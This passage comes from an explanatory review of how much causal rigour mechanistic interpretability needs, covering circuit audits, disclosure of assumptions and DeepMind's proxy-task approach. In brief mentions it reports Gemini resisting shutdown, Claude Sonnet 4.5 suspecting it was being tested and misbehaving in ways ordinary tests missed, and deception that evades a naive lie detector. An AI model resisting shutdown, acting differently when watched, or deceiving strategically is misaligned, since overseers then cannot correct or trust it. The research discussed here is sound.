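Beating random networks also does not show which of several explanations is correct. As in the dice model with a duplicated component, two equally small circuits can each reproduce every output and still be incomplete. Méloux and colleagues show how interventions can reveal what is missing. In their example, components A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit without A predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit without B in the same way. Before running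 those tests, the researcher should report that either component is enough to reproduce the outputs, rather than pick one.

The explanation an analysis produces often depends on the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) analysed the same model on the same task in many defensible ways and turned each result into a claim about the location and size of the responsible circuit. Two analyses disagreed 73% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of the analyses, placed the circuit in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, placed it in late layers.

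### An audit of causal language

An experiment supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch does not activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state such assumptions. For their main audit, one person coded 10 well-known papers. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, although 6 discussed them in part. In 5 papers, a score such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation took the place of a stated assumption, and in 3 more it partly did. The other 2 were about how such methods fail.

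A follow-up covered 30 papers, but its two coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. An abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so finding 0 out of 30 adds little. The coders also often disagreed, and a score replaced an assumption in either 19 or 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they chose the 10 papers deliberately and that the audit does not estimate how common the problem is. They unfairly fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing the problem of parallel pathways, which Makelov and colleagues raised in a paper published a year later.

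Lin and Liu's case for disclosure does not depend on the counts. For example, researchers who attribute behaviour to single features of a sparse autoencoder assume that those features are the model's own units. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If the researchers had stated their assumption, readers would have known that the claim was at risk.

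Lin and Liu want each paper to say whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions. They also want authors to test at least one assumption, or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed. They recognise that these statements could become boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for this.

### How much causal rigour is needed?

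Some researchers would rather judge explanations by what people can do with them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, tests on current models that stand in for problems with future ones.

The team's case rests partly on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. The scores improved, but the team could not tell how much the improvement mattered. It learned more by testing autoencoders on tasks. The researchers had predicted that probes built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody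 had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

Partial understanding can also be enough. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting a test, the best method used a direction from a single pair of prompts, and it exposed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. When Gemini resisted shutdown, the DeepMind team read the model's reasoning, edited the prompt, and stopped there because the edit worked. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports a complaint by Orgad and colleagues that few findings about mechanisms have led to concrete improvements in performance.

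This approach is compatible with causal tests, since a prompt edit is an intervention. The team counts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. For instance, if one direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests. The team rejects the idea that useful work has to wait for a full account of the mechanism. It also notes that networks compensate for disabled parts, so even careful interventions can give unclear results.

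Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail on the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, steering directions that become unreliable on unfamiliar prompts, and autoencoder probes that fail on new data. The DeepMind team thinks the probes' failure shows the value of testing a method on tasks, but Joshi and colleagues consider it predictable because the training data never determined which features should carry over. With a theory that specifies which assumption to check, developers can get a warning before they deploy a model, when it is most useful.

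The DeepMind team recognises the danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Steering Sonnet 4.5 carries a similar risk, and the team says a core difficulty is telling reduced suspicion apart from side effects of the intervention. Anthropic's later experiment with unrelated directions confirmed that the concern was real. Méloux and colleagues, who consider themselves pragmatists, also warn that measuring usefulness without a random control can produce "dead salmon", or spurious findings.

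However, researchers often cannot meet the stricter standard. Joshi and colleagues concede that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain. Proofs that a method recovers a unique set of features rely on assumptions that may not hold for a deployed language model. Even a valid proof would not show that the model uses those features in its computation.

How much rigour is worth the effort depends on where someone will use the result. In the invented audit, the pet-care company could remove the medicine direction, measure both refusals and harmful answers on its own website, and keep the change if the results were acceptable. It would not need to know the whole mechanism. A hospital could not rely on the same test, because the nurses' requests had already shown a different pattern.
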